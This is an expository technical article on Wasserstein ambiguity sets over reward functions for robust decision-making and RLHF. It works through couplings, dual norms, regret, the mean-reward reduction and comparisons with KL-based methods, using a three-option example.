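# Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Distributions over Reward Functions

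## Uncertain rewards and the Wasserstein distance

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action. A decision maker who knew the right numbers could look for the policy with the highest expected reward, but in many problems nobody knows them. People estimate the reward from ratings, comparisons or demonstrations, and errors in the estimate can change which choice looks best. In one approach from operations research, the decision maker replaces the single estimate with a probability distribution over reward functions, considers every distribution close to it, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable one. Researchers call this collection of distributions an ambiguity set. The version treated here measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

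### Rewards and policies as vectors

With finitely many options, a reward function is a list of numbers r = (r₁, …, rₙ), the reward vector. A policy is a list of probabilities π = (π₁, …, πₙ), none negative, that sum to one. The expected reward of the policy is the inner product of the two lists:

⟨π, r⟩ = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + … + πₙrₙ

The three-option example has options A, B and C with estimated rewards r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2). Going by the estimate, always choosing A earns 1.0, an even split between A and B earns 0.9, and a uniform choice among all three earns about 0.67. No mixture can beat the best single option when the reward vector is known, because the inner product is linear in π. Randomising can only help if something about r is in doubt. (In problems that unfold over time the same product holds, with an occupancy vector, the discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, in the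 place of π.)

### Why the reward is uncertain

The most obvious reason is scarce data. Developers of language models usually fit a reward to pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers option i to option j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/β)), where β sets how noisy the judgements are. If β = 1 and the numbers in the three-option example are the true rewards, a rater prefers A to B only about 55% of the time, and it takes about 400 independent comparisons for that lead to be two standard errors above an even split. Comparing A with C takes only about two dozen. The ranking at the top decides the choice, but it takes the most comparisons to establish. Comparisons also determine only the differences between rewards, since adding the same constant to all three leaves every preference probability unchanged.

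Demonstrations leave a different kind of uncertainty about rewards. If a competent expert always chooses A, an observer can infer that A has the largest reward, but not much else. The reward vectors (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.1, 0.9) both fit this behaviour. More demonstrations of the same choice cannot distinguish them, even though they imply different choices if A becomes unavailable.

There may also be no single reward to find. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) models each user as having their own reward function, so a population of users defines a probability distribution over reward functions. Suppose half the users value the three options at (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and the other half at (0.6, 1.0, 0.2). The mean reward vector is (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), so B is now the best option on average even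 though half the population prefers A. Expected reward depends on the population only through this mean, again by linearity. A reward distribution can therefore represent either one person's uncertainty or disagreement among many people.

### Optimising a proxy as if it were true

A decision maker who chooses the option with the highest estimated reward tends to choose one whose reward is overestimated. Suppose A, B and C were equally good, and each estimate had an independent normal error with standard deviation s. The largest of the three estimates would overstate the reward by about 0.85s on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, discuss this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, in which a decision tuned to one data set disappoints on another even when both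 come from the same distribution.

Here the decision maker only gets less reward than estimated, but hard optimisation can also lower the true reward, which the literature calls over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

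The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. To say how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, a measure of how much the probabilities have shifted. With d for its square root, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the noise in the Bradley–Terry model). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. More comparison data raised the gold scores and softened the decline, though below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

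Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation effort would go into selecting noise, but the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. The observed fall therefore requires a different kind of noise, or errors in the regions towards which optimisation pushes the policy. Some proxy errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-n sampling under it cannot produce a systematic decline. The rise and fall also occurs outside learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where grading rubrics supplied the training reward, the gold score on a medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy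 score kept rising to 72%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy. The log M term comes from a limit on how many responses the data can cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the best of N draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N), so no method of fitting the proxy can gain more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) from the data. A separate argument caps the gain at σ√(2K), and the smaller of the two caps applies.

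Because of the logarithm, raising the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000, the range in their experiments, increases √(log M) by only about 40%. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and noiseless labels, the predicted curve fitted the peak gold reward closely. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for growth like √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the slow growth is much better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by consulting the gold model, but a developer who has only the proxy cannot do this and so cannot see where to stop.

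### One estimate, a set of rewards, or a set of distributions

Someone who trusts the estimate maximises ⟨π, r̂⟩ and always picks A in the three-option example. Someone more careful might write down a set of reward vectors that could be true and maximise the lowest expected reward over that set. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, call this robust optimisation, which treats uncertainty without using probabilities. They compare it with distributionally robust optimisation, where the set contains probability distributions and the decision maker guards against the worst expectation under any of them.

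A set of distributions can express that a large error is possible but unlikely, which a set of reward vectors cannot. Suppose the possible reward vectors are the two from the divided population, (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 1.0, 0.2). A decision maker who guards against both without any view of their likelihood chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. This mixture earns about 0.87 whichever vector holds, while always choosing A could earn as little as 0.6. If the decision maker has reason to believe that (0.6, 1.0, 0.2) has a probability of at most one quarter, the expected reward from A is at least ¾ × 1.0 + ¼ × 0.6 = 0.90. This is better than the mixture, so A is again the robust choice. If the set instead included every distribution on the two vectors, it would include certainty on either one, and the mixture would be the robust choice.

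The decision maker still needs a rule for which distributions belong in the set. KL divergence is a popular choice for this too, but it works badly when the distribution at the centre of the set puts all its probability on one point, as it does when the centre is a single learned reward. A distribution at finite KL divergence from the centre cannot place probability where the centre places none, so a KL ball around a point mass contains only that point mass. Certain other divergences are too permissive. As Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, they let a fixed amount of probability move to any destination, however extreme.

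Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the difference between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance with the grey levels of a photograph. A camera that loses contrast records a histogram slightly different from the true one. They compare the recorded picture with the true picture and with one too dark to be useful. The dark picture is closer to the recorded one by KL divergence (2.33 against 5.05), but the true picture is closer by Wasserstein distance (30.7 against 84.0). KL divergence compares the heights of the histograms one grey level at a time and ignores how far apart the levels are. Applied to rewards, it would similarly treat an error of 0.1 and an error of 10 as equally serious.

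### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Let P and Q be two distributions over reward vectors. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution γ for a pair (r, r′) in which r on its own has distribution P and r′ on its own has distribution Q. It amounts to a shipping plan, which specifies how much probability goes from each starting vector r to each destination r′. A norm of the difference, ‖r − r′‖, gives the price of moving one unit of probability. The Wasserstein distance of order q is

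W_q(P, Q) = ( min over couplings γ of E_γ[ ‖r − r′‖^q ] )^(1/q), for q ≥ 1.

The minimum matters because many plans can turn one distribution into the other. Suppose P puts half its probability on (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and half on (0.6, 1.0, 0.2), while Q puts half on (0.6, 1.0, 0.2) and half on (0.6, 0.8, 0.2). Let q = 1, and let the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute differences, measure the distance between vectors. Shifting each half to the next vector listed gives a total of ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4. Leaving the shared half in place and moving the other half directly gives ½ × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the Wasserstein distance. With finitely many vectors, finding the best plan is the transportation problem of linear programming.

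When P is a point mass, there is only one way to move its probability to Q, since it all starts at one point. Let P put all its probability on (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), and let Q keep half there and put half on (0.6, 1.0, 0.2). Here P is the single estimate and Q is the divided population. Moving from the first point to the second lowers A by 0.4, raises B by 0.2 and leaves C unchanged, so the move has ℓ1 length 0.6.

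| Order | Calculation | Distance from P to Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q = 1 | ½ × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| q = 2 | √(½ × 0.6²) | about 0.42 |
| q = ∞ | length of the longest move | 0.60 |

For q = ∞, a maximum replaces the average, so the distance is the length of the longest move in the plan that keeps its longest move as short as possible. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts this version with order 1 to show a limitation of order-1 balls.

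If a share m of a point mass moves a length L, the order-q Wasserstein distance between the original and new distributions is m^(1/q) × L. At order 1, this is mass times length. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) treats that product as a fair description of a usable model, which may be slightly wrong all the time or badly wrong on rare occasions, but not badly wrong often. Higher orders limit rare, large errors more tightly. Within a distance of 0.30, a tenth of the probability can move a length of 3.0 when q = 1, about 0.95 when q = 2, and 0.30 when q = ∞.

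### Dual norms and regret

The dual norm determines how much a policy could lose when the reward vector moves by a given length. For a norm ‖·‖, the dual norm of a vector z is the largest value of ⟨z, v⟩ over all vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. An example policy is π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

If the ℓ1 norm measures the move, the worst unit move takes the whole unit from the reward of A, the most probable option. Expected reward then falls by 0.5, the largest entry of π, which is its ℓ∞ norm. Under the ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, the worst unit move points directly against π and lowers expected reward by √(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), about 0.62, which is the ℓ2 norm of π. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every reward can drop by a full unit, so expected reward falls by 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, the ℓ1 norm of π. The dual of ℓ1 is thus ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

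A low expected reward does not always reflect a poor choice. If all three rewards in the example fell by 0.5, to (0.5, 0.3, −0.3), a policy that always chooses A would earn half as much as before, and no other policy would have done better. Regret separates the two situations. It is the shortfall of a policy against the best policy for the reward that turns out to hold:

Reg(π, r) = max over β of ⟨β, r⟩ − ⟨π, r⟩

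where β ranges over all policies. The maximum is just the largest entry of r. Always choosing A has zero regret under (0.5, 0.3, −0.3), and a regret of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 under (0.6, 1.0, 0.2).

With a distribution over rewards, regret can be defined in two ways, depending on whether the comparison policy is chosen before or after the reward is drawn. Ex ante regret compares π with the single policy that does best on average over the distribution. In the divided population the mean vector is (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), so always choosing A has an ex ante regret of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Ex post regret compares π with the best policy for each reward drawn and then averages, so always choosing A has an ex post regret of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. Ex post regret is always at least as large as ex ante regret, because the comparison policy can be different for each reward.

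### Origins of Wasserstein robust optimisation

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn trace the idea of optimising against an unknown distribution to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a seller who must order stock without knowing the distribution of demand. Wasserstein balls came later. An early paper by Pflug and Wozabal dates from 2007, but for years the available methods needed global optimisation, which took heavy computation and might not find the true worst case. In 2015, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used a ball of order 1 centred on the observed data, with equal weight on each data point. They showed that, for a broad class of loss functions, the worst-case expected loss over the ball equals the optimal value of a finite convex program, which standard software can solve. They also proved that if the ball contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence, then the worst-case expected loss is,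 with at least that confidence, an upper bound on the decision's actual expected loss.

Two papers released within days of each other in 2016 removed most of the restrictions. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allowed almost any centre and almost any penalty for moving probability, including penalties that are not distances. Their main applications concerned random processes over time, such as the reserves of an insurer at risk of ruin. Gao and Kleywegt covered every order q ≥ 1 and described the worst case. When the centre consists of N data points and a worst-case distribution exists, at least one such distribution moves each data point to a single new place, except that one point may be split between two places. Both papers rest on the same duality result, which reduces a search over infinitely many distributions to a search over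 one non-negative number that acts as a penalty per unit of transport.

In these works the uncertain quantity is typically a demand, an asset return or an insurance claim. Under the same theorems it can also be a reward vector, with the lowest expected reward in place of the highest expected cost. Work on sequential decisions has mostly treated the transition probabilities between states as ambiguous instead. Abdullah and colleagues, for instance, kept the reward function fixed and trained policies against the worst dynamics within a Wasserstein ball around a reference simulator. In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the use of transport for robustness in terms of balls around nominal dynamics. Wang and colleagues instead draw the ball around the reward, with a point mass on the learned reward model at its centre.

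## What a Wasserstein ball of reward distributions contains

A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of a chosen one. The ball of radius δ around a reward distribution P₀ is

U_δ(P₀) = { P : W_q(P, P₀) ≤ δ }

Four choices determine it: the centre, the transport cost, the order and the radius.

### The four choices

The centre P₀ is the decision maker's best description of the reward before allowing for error. Wang and colleagues use a point mass on the proxy reward r̂, but P₀ can also spread probability over several reward vectors. An ensemble of separately trained reward models gives a centre with equal probability on each model's reward vector, and a survey of users could give one with a different vector for each group.

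When the transport cost is a norm of the difference between two reward vectors, the radius δ has the same units as the reward. Under the ℓ1 norm, a radius of 0.3 is enough to lower one reward by 0.3 for certain, or three rewards by 0.1 each. Under the ℓ∞ norm it is enough to lower all three by 0.3, so a radius means nothing without its norm. (With many prompts, Wang and colleagues apply the same limit δ to each prompt separately. The rest of this section deals with a single prompt or a single choice.)

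If the centre is a point mass on r̂, a distribution P belongs to the ball of order q exactly when

( E_P[ ‖R − r̂‖^q ] )^(1/q) ≤ δ

where R is a reward vector drawn from P. At order 1 this limits the average size of the error in the estimate, at order 2 the root-mean-square error, and at order ∞ the largest possible error. The average is never larger than the root-mean-square, which is never larger than the maximum. Raising the order at a fixed radius can therefore remove distributions from the ball but cannot add any.

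### Three members of one ball

In the three-option example, let r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2), with the ℓ1 norm, order 1 and δ = 0.3. One member of the ball is a point mass at (0.7, 0.8, 0.2), which means the estimate overstates A's reward by 0.3. Another spreads its probability evenly over the six vectors obtained by raising or lowering a single reward in r̂ by 0.3. A third leaves nine tenths of the probability at r̂ and moves one tenth to (−2.0, 0.8, 0.2), where A is by far the worst option. That tenth moves a distance of 3.0, so the Wasserstein distance from the point mass at r̂ is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3.

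| Member | Mean reward vector | Distance, q = 1 | Distance, q = 2 | Distance, q = ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted point mass | (0.7, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spread over six vectors | (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One tenth moved by 3.0 | (0.7, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.95 | 3.00 |

The ball also contains continuous distributions. Independent normal errors on the three rewards stay inside it if each has a standard deviation of at most about 0.125. At order 2 the limit falls to about 0.115. At order ∞ no normal error is small enough, because a normal variable can take arbitrarily large values.

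The shifted point mass and the distribution with the rare disaster have the same mean, so a policy that always chooses A has an expected reward of 0.7 under both. Going from order 1 to order 2 removes the distribution with the rare disaster from the ball but leaves the shifted point mass inside, so it does not improve this policy's worst expected reward.

### The mean-reward reduction

Wang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Since expected reward is linear in the reward vector, only the mean of P matters:

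E_P[⟨π, R⟩] = ⟨π, E_P[R]⟩

It remains to find out which mean vectors the ball contains. Write r̄₀ for the mean of the centre. The claim is that, for every order q ≥ 1,

some P in U_δ(P₀) has mean s if and only if ‖s − r̄₀‖ ≤ δ.

To see that no mean can lie further away than δ, take any P in the ball, with mean s, and any coupling of P with P₀. Let R be the reward vector drawn from P, R₀ its partner drawn from P₀, and D = R − R₀ the move between them. The average move is s − r̄₀, and

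‖s − r̄₀‖ = ‖E[D]‖ ≤ E[‖D‖] ≤ ( E[‖D‖^q] )^(1/q)

Both steps use Jensen's inequality: a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The first step applies it to the norm, and the second to the q-th power. Moves in opposite directions cancel in the average move, but the transport cost counts all of them, which is why the spread-out member in the table is at the full distance δ from P₀ even though it has the same mean. The chain holds for every coupling. For an optimal coupling, the right-hand side is W_q(P, P₀), which is at most δ.

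For the other direction, let s be any vector with ‖s − r̄₀‖ ≤ δ, and let Δ = s − r̄₀. Adding Δ to every reward vector in the centre, without changing the probabilities, gives a distribution with mean s. This shift moves all the probability by the same distance, ‖Δ‖, so the average distance moved is ‖Δ‖ at every order. The new distribution is therefore at most ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ from the centre, which puts it in the ball.

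The second half of the proof shifts the whole centre, which may be impossible when rewards are bounded. Suppose a single option has a reward between 0 and 1, and the centre puts half its probability on each end. To lower the mean from 0.5 to 0.4, the half at 1 has to move down to 0.8, because the half at 0 cannot go lower. The Wasserstein distance from the centre is then ½ × 0.2 = 0.1 at order 1 but √(½ × 0.2²), about 0.14, at order 2, so the order matters again. If the centre is a point mass and the permitted rewards form an interval, the reachable means are the permitted vectors within δ of r̂, whatever the order.

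### What the reduction means for the policy

The worst-case value of a policy over the ball is the smallest value of ⟨π, s⟩ over all vectors s within δ of r̄₀, so the problem reduces to ordinary robust optimisation over a set of reward vectors rather than distributions. When the objective is linear in the reward, a Wasserstein ball therefore loses the usual advantage of a set of distributions, which is that it can express that a large error is possible but unlikely. An error of 0.3 with probability 1 lowers the worst case by the same amount as an error of 3.0 with probability 0.1.

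Therefore, neither the order nor the spread of the centre affects the policy. Suppose two reward models both give the three options (0.8, 0.9, 0.2), while two others give (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 1.0, 0.2). Both pairs have the same mean. Balls of equal radius around them contain the same mean vectors, so every policy has the same worst-case value over both balls. Developers often read disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that the reward is unreliable. A Wasserstein ball with a fixed radius and norm does not account for this disagreement, so the decision maker would have to build it into the radius or the norm.

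The reduction also means that the ball's guarantee can hold even when the true reward distribution lies outside the ball. Suppose half the users value the options at (2.0, 0.8, 0.2) and half at (0.0, 0.8, 0.2). This population is at a distance of 1.0 from the point mass on r̂, far outside a ball of radius 0.3. But its mean is exactly r̂, so every policy has the same expected reward as under r̂, and the worst-case value over the ball is still a valid lower bound. The radius therefore has to cover only the error in the average reward, however much users disagree.

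The bound applies to expected reward, not individual draws. If the distribution with the rare disaster is the true one, always choosing A has an expected reward of 0.7 but yields −2.0 one time in ten.

The reduction still holds when the objective includes terms that do not involve the reward, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. It also holds for ex ante regret, the objective that Wang and colleagues optimise, which compares two expected rewards under the same distribution. It fails for ex post regret, where the comparison policy changes with each reward drawn.

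### Kullback–Leibler balls only reweight

A KL ball can only reweight the reward vectors already in its centre, so it gives a decision maker with a single reward model no protection at any radius.

When the centre is an ensemble, a KL ball contains reweightings of its members. If the centre puts equal weight on (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 1.0, 0.2), a KL ball of radius 0.13 contains the distributions that give each vector a weight between about one quarter and three quarters. Their means form a line segment from (0.7, 0.95, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.85, 0.2). At a radius of log 2, about 0.69, the ball contains every reweighting, so a larger radius adds no more distributions.

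C has a reward of 0.2 throughout, because both vectors agree on it. If both models had overrated C in the same way, no KL ball around them would contain the correction. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3 around the same centre contains distributions whose means differ from the centre's in every direction, including C's. The KL ball does still respond to disagreement, since the segment is longer when the models are further apart.

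In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023) prefer the Wasserstein distance to KL divergence for much the same reasons as Gao and Kleywegt. They also note that Wasserstein problems usually take more computation, because finding the worst case requires searching for the best place to move each point. The mean-reward reduction removes that search when the uncertain quantity is the reward vector itself and the objective is linear.

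### The effective reward under a KL penalty

The KL approach has a convenient closed form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, use to connect several existing ways of combining reward models. They replace the single score of a response with a distribution p over possible scores. An imaginary adversary may then choose any other distribution Q over the scores, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from p. The effective reward of the response is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

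r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

To derive the right-hand side, define a tilted distribution Q* proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is the second term.

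If β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary close to p. The exponential is then close to 1 − r/β, and the effective reward tends to the mean of p, which for an ensemble is the average score. If β is close to zero, the adversary can reweight p with almost no penalty. For an ensemble of K models with lowest score r_min, the smallest score then dominates the sum. The effective reward lies between r_min and r_min + β log K, so it tends to the worst member's score as β goes to zero.

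Hahami and colleagues illustrate the scale with an ensemble of ten models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two flag it. If the high score is 1 and the low score is 0, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

Tilting the distribution raises the combined weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to about 40% at β = 1 and to nearly 100% at β = 0.1.

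The last column shows a third common rule, which subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's variance from its mean. It equals the effective reward exactly if p is normal. For this lopsided ensemble it is a good approximation at large β, but at β = 0.05 it falls below the lowest score any member gave, which no reweighting of the ensemble could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance, which already has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

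These results are mathematical derivations, and no experiments show which β works in training. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient that keeps the policy near its reference model, which they say is for simplicity. The formula uses a fixed penalty per unit of divergence rather than a ball with a fixed radius. With a fixed radius, β becomes a multiplier whose value depends on the radius and the scores.

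Another difference is that the adversary treats each response separately. For the two-model ensemble above, taking the worst score of each option gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.2), which matches neither model's scores. The policy would choose B, with a worst-case score of 0.8. An adversary that must choose one weighting of the two models for all options is less powerful. Against that adversary, choosing A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 guarantees about 0.87, as shown in section 1. Treating each response separately is simpler to compute, but it loses the protection that comes from mixing options whose errors cannot all occur together.

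The effective reward depends on p. If all the members of an ensemble give a response the same score, its effective reward is that score for every β, even if they are all wrong. A standard reward model trained on comparisons outputs one number, so it supplies no p. Hahami and colleagues suggest using either an ensemble or a model with a Bayesian final layer, which outputs a mean and a variance, and they stress that the variance has to track real uncertainty. Training on yes-or-no labels makes this harder because a 51% preference and a 99% preference are recorded the same way.

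### Balls around preferences and demonstrations

Much of the related work instead centres the ball on the data used to learn the reward. This is more practical because the data already exist, whereas someone has to posit a set of plausible rewards. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) raise this objection to earlier work that optimises against a class of target reward models, noting that it is unclear how to choose the class.

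A change in the data affects the reward only through the estimator, and the size of the effect varies widely. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, where β is again the noise in the judgements, the estimated lead of A is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If 5% of the raters change their answer in favour of B, the lead falls to zero. Now suppose 98% prefer one response to another. The estimated lead is 3.89, and the same 5% would reduce it by 1.3, to 2.59. A ball around the reward would put an explicit limit on both changes.

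Responses that nobody compared are harder still, because their rewards depend on how the reward model generalises, and reweighting the existing comparisons cannot add evidence about them. Yet optimisation tends to push a policy towards these responses.

Mandal and colleagues use a ball based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They want the reward model to keep working when the prompts change. At each training step, their algorithm takes a small batch of comparisons, finds the weights within the ball that maximize the reward model's loss, and updates the model on the reweighted batch. When trained on one preference collection and tested on two others, the robust reward models were more accurate on average, with a marked gain on reasoning.

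The output is still a single reward model, however, and the next stage treats it as correct. Mandal and colleagues make that stage robust too, but their ball there is around the distribution of prompts, and the learned reward stays fixed. This protects the policy against unusual prompts but not against an error in the score of a particular response. A ball around the reward protects against such errors.

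*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more likely the trained model makes a response than a reference model does. Each data point is a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. The paper places a Wasserstein ball or a KL ball around the distribution of these data points and minimises the worst-case DPO loss over that ball.

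Neither the Wasserstein version nor the KL version is practical to solve exactly for a large model, so both are approximated. The approximation for the Wasserstein ball of order 2 adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to the radius times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the data. The penalty is large when small changes to the data would change the loss a lot. It approximates the worst case well when the number of data points, n, is large and the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The approximation for the KL ball gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss, using an exponential factor much like the one in the effective reward.

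In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained small models on preferences that mostly rewarded fear in a text, then tested them on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences matched the training preferences and got worse as the two diverged, while the performance of both robust versions stayed steady.

On general benchmarks, the Wasserstein version did worse than the KL version. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for following instructions was 0.55 under ordinary DPO, 0.62 under the Wasserstein version and 0.74 under the KL version. On mathematics, the three scores were 0.08, 0.06 and 0.19. The experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model included only the KL version because of the compute required. The better geometry of the Wasserstein distance did not produce better results here, but the test used an approximation to the Wasserstein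 ball, and the ball was around data, so it is only weak evidence about balls around rewards.

Robustness also slows learning in Xu and colleagues' theory. The proven bound on the error in the policy parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4) for both robust versions, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

In earlier work on demonstrations, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, Dong and Zeng (2020) infer experts' objectives from their decisions, for example how a portfolio manager trades off risk against profit. They centre an order-1 ball on the observed decisions and choose the parameters that best explain the decisions in the worst case over that ball, which limits how much a few outliers in a small sample can distort the result.

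*Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2024) applies the same idea to a network of radars whose signals an observer records with noise. The method reconstructs the radars' utility functions, and its error is measured by comparing the best trade-offs the reconstructed functions imply with the true ones. In 100 simulations with three radars, the robust method had a slightly higher average error than a direct fit (0.069 against 0.063) but roughly halved the worst-case error, from 0.90 to 0.46. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) extends the method to other groups of agents, such as drones.

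These methods handle noise in the observed decisions, but not the ambiguity that remains when several reward vectors explain the decisions perfectly. This ambiguity persists even when the ball around the observed choices has radius zero. The estimator selects one of these vectors by some convention, and the ball gives no protection if a different one is true.

Zhu and colleagues separate the two problems for this reason. They describe Baheri's 2023 proposal to measure the ambiguity directly, using a Wasserstein metric to quantify the spread of rewards consistent with an expert's behaviour. They caution that the answer depends strongly on how one represents the rewards and on the metric between them.

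## How the transport cost shapes the worst case

The mean-reward reduction leaves a ball of reward vectors around r̂, and the transport cost determines its shape. Even at the same radius, different shapes make different policies look safe.

### The worst-case value as a penalty

Take a point mass on r̂ as the centre. (With any other centre, its mean replaces r̂ throughout.) Each mean vector in the ball equals r̂ + v for some error v with ‖v‖ ≤ δ. The worst-case value of a policy π is therefore

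V(π) = ⟨π, r̂⟩ + min over ‖v‖ ≤ δ of ⟨π, v⟩

If the ball allows an error v, it also allows −v, so the minimum of ⟨π, v⟩ is minus its maximum. By the definition of the dual norm, written ‖·‖_*, the maximum over errors of length at most one is ‖π‖_*. Over errors of length at most δ it is δ times as large. Hence

V(π) = ⟨π, r̂⟩ − δ‖π‖_*

In *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) prove this formula for sequential decisions, using order-1 balls with any norm and any centre. They point out that it is a form of regularisation, because it subtracts a convex penalty, weighted by the radius, from the ordinary objective. The penalty depends only on how the policy distributes its probability, not on r̂.

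### The worst error under each norm

The worst errors are the unit moves from section 1, scaled to length δ. Under ℓ1, the adversary lowers only the reward of the option the policy is most likely to pick, by the full δ, so the penalty is δ times that option's probability. If two options tie for most likely, lowering either one's reward gives the same penalty. Under ℓ2, each reward falls in proportion to the option's probability, so the reward of an option the policy never picks doesn't change. Under ℓ∞, every reward falls by the full δ.

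The ℓ1 norm therefore suits a reward model whose score for one response may be badly wrong, while the ℓ∞ norm suits one that may score every response too high.

In the three-option example, with r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and δ = 0.5, the best policies are as follows.

| Transport cost | Best policy | Worst mean reward vector | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) or (1.0, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.65 |
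| ℓ2 | about (0.65, 0.35, 0) | about (0.56, 0.56, 0.2) | 0.56 |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.50 |

For the ℓ1 row, Wang and colleagues prove that there is always a best policy that splits its probability equally among the k options with the highest estimates, for some k. If the policy can give no option more than probability m, it does best by giving m to the top option, m to the next, and so on until the probability runs out. The value is linear in m between the points m = 1/k, where a further option comes in, so the optimum lies at one of those points. That leaves three candidates. Always choosing A is worth 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.50, splitting equally between A and B is worth 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and the uniform policy is worth about 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50.

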